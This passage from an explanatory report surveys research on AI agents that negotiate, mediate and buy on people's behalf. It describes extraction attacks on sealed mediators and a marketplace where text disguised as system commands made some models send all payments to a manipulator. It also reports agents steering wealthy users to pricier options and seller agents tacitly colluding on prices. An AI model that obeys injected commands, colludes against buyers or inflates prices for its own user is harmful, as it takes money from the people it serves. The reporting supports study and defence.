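The parties can also give their secrets to one AI that is unable to pass them on, instead of spreading the calculation over many agents. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* and call such setups *trusted capable model environments*. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. For example, two research groups could submit their current projects and receive only a yes or no on whether they are competing. The model must keep nothing between uses, information must flow only along the agreed paths, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that each requirement was only partly achievable.

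The usual way to build such a machine is a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a chip that encrypts its memory and blocks access by other software, including the operating system, and by whoever runs the server. Through *remote attestation*, the chip signs a fingerprint of the program it is running together with a fresh random number from the user. The user can then check that the chip is running the agreed program and that nobody is replaying an old signature.

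*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a bargaining problem. An inventor has to explain an idea before an investor will pay for it, but once the investor knows the idea, he can use it without paying. Suppose the idea is worth 100 with investment and 40 to the inventor alone. Without protection, she says nothing and keeps 40. In the proposed scheme, each side sends an agent into the sealed machine, where the inventor's agent reveals everything and the two agents bargain. If both accept a deal, the machine releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes the session. In the paper's model, the two sides split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

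A mathematical proof about the idea would be a weaker substitute, because the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little petrol, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. An agent inside the machine could avoid this mistake by looking at the idea itself. Inspection works for a design or a document, but it works less well for the highest price Ben would pay for a bicycle, because his agent has only his word for it.

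The agents can make mistakes, so the investor gives his agent a spending limit, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one example, ideas are worth between 0 and 1 and the inventor's share is 60%. Payment errors of up to 0.4 would eliminate the investor's expected gain without a spending limit, but with one he still expects a gain until the errors reach 0.6.

Stephenson and colleagues also ask how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. They divide it among machines from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a chance p of detection and the penalty is C, the secret is safe up to a value of

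k · C · (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With three colluders, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 1 million, the limit is 21 million. Under this formula, the theft counts as detected if any one of the three breaches is detected. The paper derives the formula from an inequality that instead requires all three to be detected, which would lower the limit to about 430,000. The general idea holds despite this inconsistency, but whether the scheme can protect very large secrets depends on which version is right.

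### What the parties have to trust

Sealing the machine doesn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers. Duddu and He built a system with three small open models on an Nvidia H100 chip and tested it on documents containing names, places and dates that the answers must not reveal. When attackers designed questions to extract these details, two of the unprotected models leaked them every time and the third did so 59% of the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. Leakage fell to between 1% and 3%. Response time rose from 2 or 3 seconds to about 11, or about 40 with a rewrite, which is still much faster than cryptography.

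The true leakage may be higher. An automatic tool marked the sensitive details, and leaks of anything it missed weren't counted. Qwen3-8B also checked and rewrote the answers before judging whether they still hinted at a secret, so it may have missed the same hints both times.

The length of an answer or the choice of records that the machine reads can reveal private information. Duddu and He pad every answer to a fixed length and have the model read the whole database for each batch of questions, but reading the whole database becomes impractical beyond about 100,000 records. They leave out attacks on the chip itself, such as measuring its power use, although researchers have broken into sealed hardware this way.

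The parties must also trust the model and the chip's manufacturer, which controls the keys behind every attestation. A fingerprint proves which model is running, but not that it is fair, competent or free of hidden instructions. To check the system fully, the parties must also be able to examine the code and the model's weights, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models. Shumailov and colleagues add that someone has to host the machine. Secure multi-party computation requires no trust in a model or a chip, but it can't do the reading and judging that the parties wanted an AI to do.

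### A small central AI or a shared tool

While it runs, the sealed mediator has the same information as a central AI. It reads both sides' secrets, so it can find a deal that neither agent could have found alone. If it has to rely on what people tell it, it also has the same weaknesses as a central AI that must ask people for their information.

The sealed mediator has less authority than a central AI. A central AI that serves the same people for years accumulates knowledge about them and can apply it to questions they never asked. The sealed mediator answers one agreed question, and either side can refuse to use it. In the scheme of Stephenson and colleagues, the two agents inside even keep their separate goals. The mediator is therefore better thought of as a tool of many agents, as long as the principals choose the model and the prompt. If a provider writes the prompt and people can't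 get the service any other way, the mediator is a central AI with unusually strong privacy protections.

Forgetting also makes it harder to catch people who exaggerate. Rosa's jobs in the shared computing budget could wait until Friday, but she could call every one of them urgent. A mediator that starts afresh each night would never detect this. Catching her requires a record of her past claims, which someone then has to keep.

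## How AI agents negotiate, and who gets the better deal

In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, AI agents mostly bargained in ordinary language, without a sealed machine or cryptography to protect their secrets. A principal can lose money in this kind of bargaining in two ways. If Ana's and Ben's agents break off their talks, both principals lose out on the 20 that the sale would have produced. If the agents settle at 59, Ben gains only 1 instead of the 10 he would get from an even split, and the other 9 goes to Ana. An experiment has to measure both how many sales fail and what prices the agents agree on to capture both kinds of loss.

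### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees for Project Deal, a market where AI agents bought and sold the employees' belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's Slack channels.

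Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same employees and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead, and nobody knew about the difference. The employees later exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

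Because models were assigned at random in the mixed markets, these markets give a fairly direct measure of what a better agent is worth. People completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in only 5.4 deals in the real market. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. The price estimates are less reliable than the deal count because the sales that took place were not a random sample, and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

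The price differences only shifted value between buyers and sellers, and they almost cancel out when both sides have the same model. By these estimates, upgrading everybody from Haiku to Opus would have raised the average price by only 23 cents. The extra deals may be partly new value, if Haiku agents missed some good trades altogether, and partly trades that Opus agents took from them. The agents made 782 sales across the four markets. The three markets that didn't count averaged 199 sales each, slightly more than the real one, so there is little sign that Haiku agents reduced the total. However, one of those three had only Opus agents, as the real market did.

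Participants hardly noticed any of this. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. They answered after seeing their results from all four markets, so they were better placed to notice a difference than an ordinary user, who never learns what another agent would have gotten. Perhaps a difference of a few dollars didn't matter much to them.

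Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, no statistically significant effect remained, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. An experiment with 69 people could miss a modest effect, but when Anthropic re-ran the trading floors of its later book market, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

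The participants were volunteers from the same company, and some wanted to be kind. One told Claude that he wished "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive, so the gap between strong and weak agents could well be larger among strangers or businesses. A deal can also destroy value if the agent lacks information about its user, as when one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

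### What makes a strong negotiator

Yale University has compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations to find out which does best and why. Its announcement of 5 December 2026 does not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). *PieArena* (2026), an earlier project co-authored by a Yale researcher, collected more than 25,000 negotiations between agents and 167 negotiating sessions with people at a business school. It found that the best agents bargain as well as MBA students.

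An agent's manner matters too. In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan, the institute's business school, reports that warmth and dominance were both associated with the results, as they are among people. Curhan, one of the organisers, concluded that ruthlessness and rudeness are not a better strategy just because the other side is a machine. A ruthless agent might win a larger share of each deal and still earn less overall if other agents walk away. The competition suggests that prompts can matter more than they did in Project Deal, where a participant might only have told an interviewer to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

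How much a weaker agent costs its principal seems to vary widely between markets. In Project Deal, the extra $2.45 a Haiku buyer paid was about 12% of the mean price. In the retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than they would have with equally capable agents on both sides. In the same negotiations, one agent bought an iPhone for $900, below the usual $1,000, although its buyer had hoped to spend $500.

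### Choosing among many businesses

A shopper's agent usually has to choose between sellers as well as haggle with one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might ask for crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches for restaurants, questions their agents, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses.

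An order is worth twice the average price of the dishes to the customer if it meets all her requirements, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the average price is $12, so the right meal is worth $24 to her. If her agent pays $14 when another suitable restaurant charges $11, an extra $3 goes from her to the restaurant. If it orders from a restaurant without the outdoor seating she required, she still pays, but the $24 of value is never created. The score, *consumer welfare*, adds up the customers' gains, so it combines both kinds of loss.

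When the experimenters gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries, though the commercial models still beat always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of amenities.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to start more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor offer because it arrives early.

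The agents were hasty, choosing the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. GPT-4.1 was the most patient when hiring contractors, but it still took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, and they warn that businesses may invest in faster replies instead of better products. This description may be too strong. In their companion test of whether the order of search results matters, the three businesses were identical. If the competing proposals were equally good here too, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. The percentages would then show that agents don't wait, but not how much this hurts users when proposals differ in quality. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together.

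Some businesses in the simulation also tried to win orders with invented awards, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as system commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but the fake commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the manipulator. This shifts money from customers and honest businesses to dishonest ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may be harder to fool.

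### Closing the deal on bad terms

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in 2026, measures shifted value directly. In its marketplace, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over one product, and each side has a private limit. The seller always makes the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, and the two agents have up to ten rounds. An agent's score is the share of the available gain it secures for its principal. Ben's agent would score 0.5 if it bought the bicycle at 50, and 0.05 if it bought it at 59.

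The test used GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but the average score was at or near zero for all four models. In Ben's case, that means paying almost 60. Hardly any of the available value was lost, but the seller got almost all of it.

A separate score compares each of the agent's steps with those of a simple, sensible negotiator who gathers the relevant facts, opens with a favourable offer and concedes late. GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95% of its purchases. The other three models bargained diligently but still got a poor price in about 90% of theirs. An explicit instruction to fight for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 but hardly helped GPT-4.1.

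The sellers' agents all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and buyers running the same model did no better against them than other buyers did, so a stronger model can't explain the sellers' advantage. The sellers' high opening offers may have led to higher offers throughout the negotiation. Letting the buyers go first could test this.

The benchmark also includes a calendar task, in which one agent asks for a meeting and another protects its user's time. Agents did better on this task than in the marketplace, but their average score was still below the midpoint. The two people's preferences are exact opposites, so every free slot gives the same total value, and a slot that is bad for one person only shifts value to the other. A planner who wanted the largest total would have no reason to prefer one slot to another.

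*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) argues that when a language model plays the other side, the results depend on which model it is, so it uses a scripted opponent in 1,764 paired scenarios. This objection applies to the near-zero scores, which might improve against a seller that conceded more readily. It matters less for comparing the four buyers, which all faced the same opponent.

Poor bargaining may come from how developers train assistants rather than from limits on what a model can learn. An assistant that has learned to be agreeable may concede as soon as the other side resists. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six kinds of negotiation, including the two from Microsoft Research. After training, the model matched or beat GPT-5 family models on all six.

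### Training agents to withhold

When a seller asks how flexible Ben is on price, an honest and helpful answer costs Ben money. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to avoid such answers while still completing the task.

In their method, the agent has some facts that it needs to share and others that an opponent could exploit. It writes a reply, and a second model, which sees only the conversation, tries to work out the hidden facts from it. A judge then scores how much of each fact the second model recovered. The leakage L is the weighted average of these scores, with weights from 1 to 3 for how damaging each fact is, and U measures how far the reply advances the task. The agent's reward is

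U − 0.5 · L.

Suppose Ben's agent has to protect his limit of 60 (weight 3), his job loss (weight 2) and the date by which he needs a bicycle (weight 1). A reply that reveals only the limit has a leakage of 3/6. If its usefulness is 0.67, the reward is 0.42, compared with 0.67 for an equally useful reply that reveals none of these facts. Staying silent scores 0. For each situation the model writes several replies, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

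| Model | Leakage | Leakage with a loyalty prompt | Leakage after training | Usefulness | Usefulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 12.5% | – | 65.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 16.3% | – | 65.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin 8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |

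Prompts that asked for loyalty were unreliable, but training cut leakage sharply and made the small models more useful. Most of the improvement remained when a different model played the opponent. When Huang and colleagues left out the second model's guesses and compared Qwen3-4B's replies directly with the list of secrets, its leakage was 22.6 points higher. The leaks that remained after training with the guesses typically came from saying too much, as when an agent supported a legitimate request with a fact nobody had asked for.

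Training doesn't seem to have made the agents lie instead of disclosing information. At most 3.1% of the replies the researchers checked contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. The training also covered planted evidence, such as fabricated endorsements. Marin 8B chose the right option 51.6% of the time before training and 80.5% afterwards, though Opus 4.8 did so 87.9% of the time with no special training.

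These scores measure single replies, not the prices people end up paying. If only Ben's agent learns to keep his limit private, he should get a better price. His advantage may disappear if Ana's agent learns this too, and the two agents may miss more sales because each knows less about the other.

### When the agent knows that its user is rich

A personal agent can also cost its principal money without revealing anything to anyone. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to 32 invented users, in 325,000 trials. The users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agents chose from the same 200 options at fixed prices, so only the users' personal information differed.

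Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. The gaps came mostly from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users, rather than less expensive ones to poor users. Compared with recommendations made without any personal information, the average price of a recommended flight was $85 higher for wealthy users and $51 lower for the others.

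Some of this may be good service, since a rich traveller may prefer a comfortable seat. It is harder to defend when users ask for the cheapest flight, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations then averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, so these models mostly followed the request. Setting a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Perhaps agents interpret "cheapest" as cheap for someone with the user's income, while a dollar limit is less ambiguous.

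Hiding part of the user's profile didn't reliably reduce the gap. Blocking financial details removed most of it, but blocking employment details raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171, apparently because the model relied more on the remaining financial details. Agents could also infer wealth from emails. Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open only two messages, compared with $59 when it could read the whole inbox. It probably opened the messages about money first, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 97% of such trials.

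The users were invented, and each was either clearly rich or clearly not, which may exaggerate the effect. But no seller had to deceive the agent or learn anything about the user. If a man who asked for the cheapest ticket pays $300 more for a seat he doesn't value, the airline keeps part of it and spends the rest on comforts he didn't want.

### Which losses a central AI would remove

An all-knowing central AI would recover all the lost value, because it could identify every worthwhile trade. A central AI that had to ask people for their private information could recover the value lost to hasty choices and poor searches, since it could compare all the offers before anybody pays. It could not save every sale that fails because people hide their price limits, since the theoretical limit on trade applies to it too.

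Even the first part may not require one AI to decide for everybody. In *Magentic Marketplace*, separate agents came close to the best possible total once they had the right three businesses to choose from, so a good shared directory might be enough. But the experimenters could pick those businesses only because they knew every customer's wishes and every menu, which a real directory would have to find out.

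Shifted value is a different problem, because any sale has to divide the gain somehow. A central AI replaces haggling with a rule, so Ana no longer benefits from having Opus haggle against Ben's Haiku. But the price is fair only if the rule is fair. Under the midpoint rule, a better agent may still help Ana decide how far to overstate her number. A fixed price would make that advice useless, but it would also block some worthwhile sales.

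Giving everyone the same model would remove the advantage of having a better agent, without requiring a central AI. But it wouldn't guarantee an even split, since buyers got almost nothing when Gemini 3 Flash agents negotiated with each other.

A central AI also wouldn't remove the kind of loss that Priyanshu and colleagues found. It would have Ben's emails as well as Ana's, and if it judged what he could afford the way those agents did, it might set the price at 59 without Ana having to bargain.

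## When many agents behave like one

If everybody's agent runs on the same model, nobody has a better negotiator than anyone else. But copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which causes trouble when they compete for something scarce. A central AI can spread people across the options by planning for all of them. People who decide for themselves have no common plan, but their habits and guesses differ enough that they often spread out anyway. Separate agents built on the same model may lack both a common plan and this variety.

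### Why copies choose alike

An agent's choice depends on its model, the text in its context, the software around it and randomness in how the model picks words. If the first three are the same, the agents choose with the same probabilities, even if they never exchange a message. In an early version of the game-building test at Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth, and they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

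In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models with 301 people on questions such as "name any city in the world". Two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the researchers rewarded different answers, the rates fell to 27% for models and 4% for people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick an obscure answer, but two copies could still pick the same one.

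If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two copies match with probability Σ pᵢ². A model that always gives the same answer always matches its copy, while one that chooses evenly among n answers matches it only 1/n of the time. Copies that randomise well therefore match less often, but language models randomise poorly without help.

### Nine jobs for eight places

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured the harm from such matching. Nine agents were each responsible only for getting their own job done. Each had one last chance to submit it and couldn't see the others' choices. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. A had recently recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report still listed its capacity as zero.

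If m agents choose A and the rest choose B, the servers complete

min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)

jobs. Six or seven requests to A give the maximum of eight. If all nine agents choose A, it completes six jobs and B's two places stay empty. Agents that choose independently, each picking A with the same probability, do best when that probability is about 74%. They then complete all eight jobs a little more than half the time, and 7.40 on average.

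The researchers then showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests to A and completed between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, overused the smaller server, sending it 147 of 216 requests, and completed 4.88 jobs.

The record was accurate, and it helped Sol a great deal, since Sol's groups had completed only 2.12 jobs without it. But about half of Haiku's and Luna's agents already chose A without the record. Sending the other half there changed their totals by only a quarter of a job, up for Haiku and down for Luna.

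Selfishness doesn't explain the loss. If eight others choose A, the ninth agent has a two-in-three chance of a place there and a certain place at B. Selfish agents that knew the numbers and randomised their choices accordingly would choose A 81% of the time and complete 7.29 jobs on average. In a separate test, every Haiku agent still chose A after being told that nine jobs remained.

In the most informative version, the researchers put a random number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. The nine agents in a group either all got the same number or each got a different one. Across all the groups, each number appeared as often in one arrangement as in the other.

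| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A about equally often whether groups shared a number (160 of 216 requests) or not (158), so the gain of about two jobs came entirely from agents in the same group choosing differently. In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose B when it was higher, so it was using the number much like a private die roll. Haiku ignored the number.

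Crowding is harmless if there is enough room or time. Haiku's agents still all chose A when only six jobs remained or when they could submit a second time, but they lost nothing.

### A traffic warning that backfired

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the same researchers, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it, so an even split gives everybody 60 minutes. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes.

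The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and might crowd the recommended road. The average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents took the other road because they expected the rest to take the recommended one. With 47 agents on that road and 3 on the recommended one, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The agents saw their own travel times every day, but the pattern lasted all 100 rounds of the longest runs. The price of anarchy doesn't capture this loss, because it measures equilibria, and here almost any driver would have gained by switching.

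The same warning did not slow people down. Six groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes with it, as did six other groups that saw only the previous day's travel times. Some people consistently took the less crowded road and others consistently avoided it, and these habits roughly balanced out. The researchers then mixed people and agents in groups of 20 and gave all of them the tip and the warning.

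| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 min | – | 62 min |
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |
| 20 | – | 96 min | 96 min |

With 15 agents, the five people soon found that one road was usually almost empty, and by the last ten rounds they took it 95% of the time. This made the group's average travel time much lower than that of an all-agent group, but the remaining congestion delayed only the agents. If those agents had been driving for clients, people who delegated would have travelled 37 minutes longer than people who chose for themselves. Even with ten agents, when the group's average looked fine, the agents took about nine minutes longer than the people.

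The effect varies by model. The warning also added time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 3 to 5 minutes. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut its average under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna agents, with their usual amount of reasoning, crowded onto one road even when they saw only the tip. The instructions also asked every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing.

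People gained in the mixed groups because they differed from the agents around them. A better model can likewise lose its advantage once many agents use it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested this in the *minority game*, where players choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side gain 1 point while the others lose 1. The eleven players ran either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the weaker Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 more per round than the Flash-Lite agents. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 less per round than the Flash-Lite agents.

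Suppose the weaker agents lean towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and the stronger agents detect this and pick the other side with probability q. If the stronger agents make up a share f of the players, the two tendencies balance when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Beyond this share, the stronger agents crowd the side they expected to be empty. With ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, both estimated from the game, f* is about 14%, or between one and two of the eleven players. The experiment had at most three runs per setting, so the single Pro agent's advantage could be due to chance. The loss with six agents is easier to explain, because six of eleven players choosing the same side are always the majority.

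### Sellers that stop competing

Copies do badly when they need to choose differently, but sellers profit from choosing the same high price. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, which all bought at the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Economists call the second behaviour *tacit collusion*. Competition law is hard to apply to it because the law generally requires an agreement.

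In the market model used in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers each have a cost of 1.00 per item. Buyers pay 1.33 per item if the sellers compete and 2.05 if the sellers act as one monopolist. Acting as a monopolist raises each seller's profit per potential customer from 0.08 to 0.20. Each seller's principal is better off, so from the principal's point of view the agent has done its job well.

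Buyers pay 0.72 more per item, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from under 2% to almost 24%. Buyers lose about 0.66 per potential customer by Lee's formula for consumers' gains, while the four sellers together gain 0.48. The difference of 0.18 is a net loss from worthwhile sales that no longer happen.

High prices are hard to sustain because each seller is tempted to undercut. In Lee's market, a seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cuts each rival's to 0.08. A seller will keep its price high only if it expects the others to do the same, and to respond if it undercuts them. An agent can predict this more easily when its rivals reason as it does. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues found a similar pattern among German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing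 software, but not when only one did. The researchers could not see how the software worked, so this doesn't prove that similarity caused the rise.

Copies of the same model don't always collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that ran DeepSeek-R1 and could not communicate. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Anthropic reports collusion in games with up to eight sellers, but not how far prices rose in each. Its sellers had a private channel, which would make agreement among many sellers easier, and the two studies used different models. In Lee's markets, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopolist, while four copies of DeepSeek's model captured 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano drifted to prices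 above the monopoly level, which hurt buyers and reduced the sellers' own profits.

Competition between sellers is one of the main reasons for buyers to prefer separate agents to one AI that sets every price. If the sellers' agents collude, buyers lose the benefit of that competition. The sellers profit from the collusion and have no reason to stop it, so any remedy has to come from somebody else, such as a marketplace or a competition authority.

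### Making agents differ

The traffic game suggests that different private data alone is not enough to keep personal agents from acting alike, although Anthropic expects such data to make agents in real use vary more than its test agents. Each agent in the game saw its own roads and travel times from the past five days, and the researchers gave the agents different levels of concern about time. Almost all of them still crowded onto the same road, because the shared warning outweighed their differences. Giving the warning to only some agents worked better. When 5 of 20 agents received it and the others saw only the previous day's travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everybody did.

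Private data helps only if the model bases its choice on the part that differs. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in a task, aiming for a third of them to do so. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters with no stated purpose. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When the whole group had the same identifier, about 90% of the groups were unanimous, compared with roughly 20% for independent choices. The researchers then gave the agents different identifiers that began with the same creation time. These were all low numbers, so about 94% of the agents took part instead of a third.

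For sellers, differences in data can restore some competition. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two agents, the price rise fell from 22% to 7%. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set one price each period from a full history that included rivals' prices. They moved towards competition when they instead received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from. To judge whether pricing agents will collude, authorities therefore need to check what data the agents receive as well as which model they run.

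Using different models often helps, but not always. In the test that rewarded different answers, pairs of different models matched 8% of the time, compared with 27% for copies of the same model and 4% for people. But different models can follow the same rule. Given the same identifier, Sol and the Gemini models made the same decision at least 91% of the time, compared with 53% for independent choices.

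Mixing models had no reliable effect on prices either. In Lee's markets, two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the possible extra profit, more than four copies of either model. A market with four different models captured only 2% on average. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a large and a small version of a model left prices almost as high as before, because the small one followed the large one. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm cut the price rise to between 2% and 8%.

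Randomisation is the most direct remedy for crowding, but telling agents to randomise isn't enough. When Ezaki and colleagues told the agents with a shared identifier to choose at random and independently, more than 60% of the groups were still unanimous. Agents that each received a private random number did much better. In all 768 decisions, they took part if and only if their number was below one third. In the two-server task, a rule that assigned each agent to A or B according to its private number worked even for Haiku, which had ignored the number without a rule. Groups of Haiku agents then completed 7.46 jobs on average.

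Random numbers can't guarantee a place for all eight jobs, because sometimes too many agents draw the same server. To guarantee that, someone has to assign the places. The researchers suggest a coordinating AI that can see every waiting job, though they haven't tested one. A simple program that hands out numbered tickets might be enough. It would need to know how many jobs are waiting and how much room each server has, but nothing about the people behind the jobs.

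### When thinking alike helps

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents have agreed on a sale but lose contact before they choose a place to hand over the bicycle. If both agents run on the same model, they have a good chance of picking the same place. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded matching answers, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, while people matched 31% of the time. The models also adapted their answers to the task. They said 1 about 6% of the time when asked simply to name a positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match another player.

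Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves, without communication. An agent in this position can predict its partner's choice by working out its own. In games where both players gain by making the same choice, most models did better than the standard equilibrium. When the players had to choose differently, several smaller open models did almost as badly as possible, because predicting that a copy will think the same way doesn't determine which player should give way. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in both kinds of game.

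Two copies can also use this reasoning to cooperate when each is tempted to cheat, but only if they recognize that a copy that cheats should expect its partner to cheat too. In Anthropic's repeated version of such a game, the agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy, which led them to cheat at the same time and lowered everyone's reward.

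## Who holds power under each arrangement

A coordinator that assigns eight places to nine agents has to leave one out, and whoever decides which one has power over all nine people the agents represent. With a central AI, this power depends on how much each person's wishes count and who decides how much they count. Among personal agents, it comes from money, the quality of the agents, data, and control of the service they run on.

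### The weights inside a central AI

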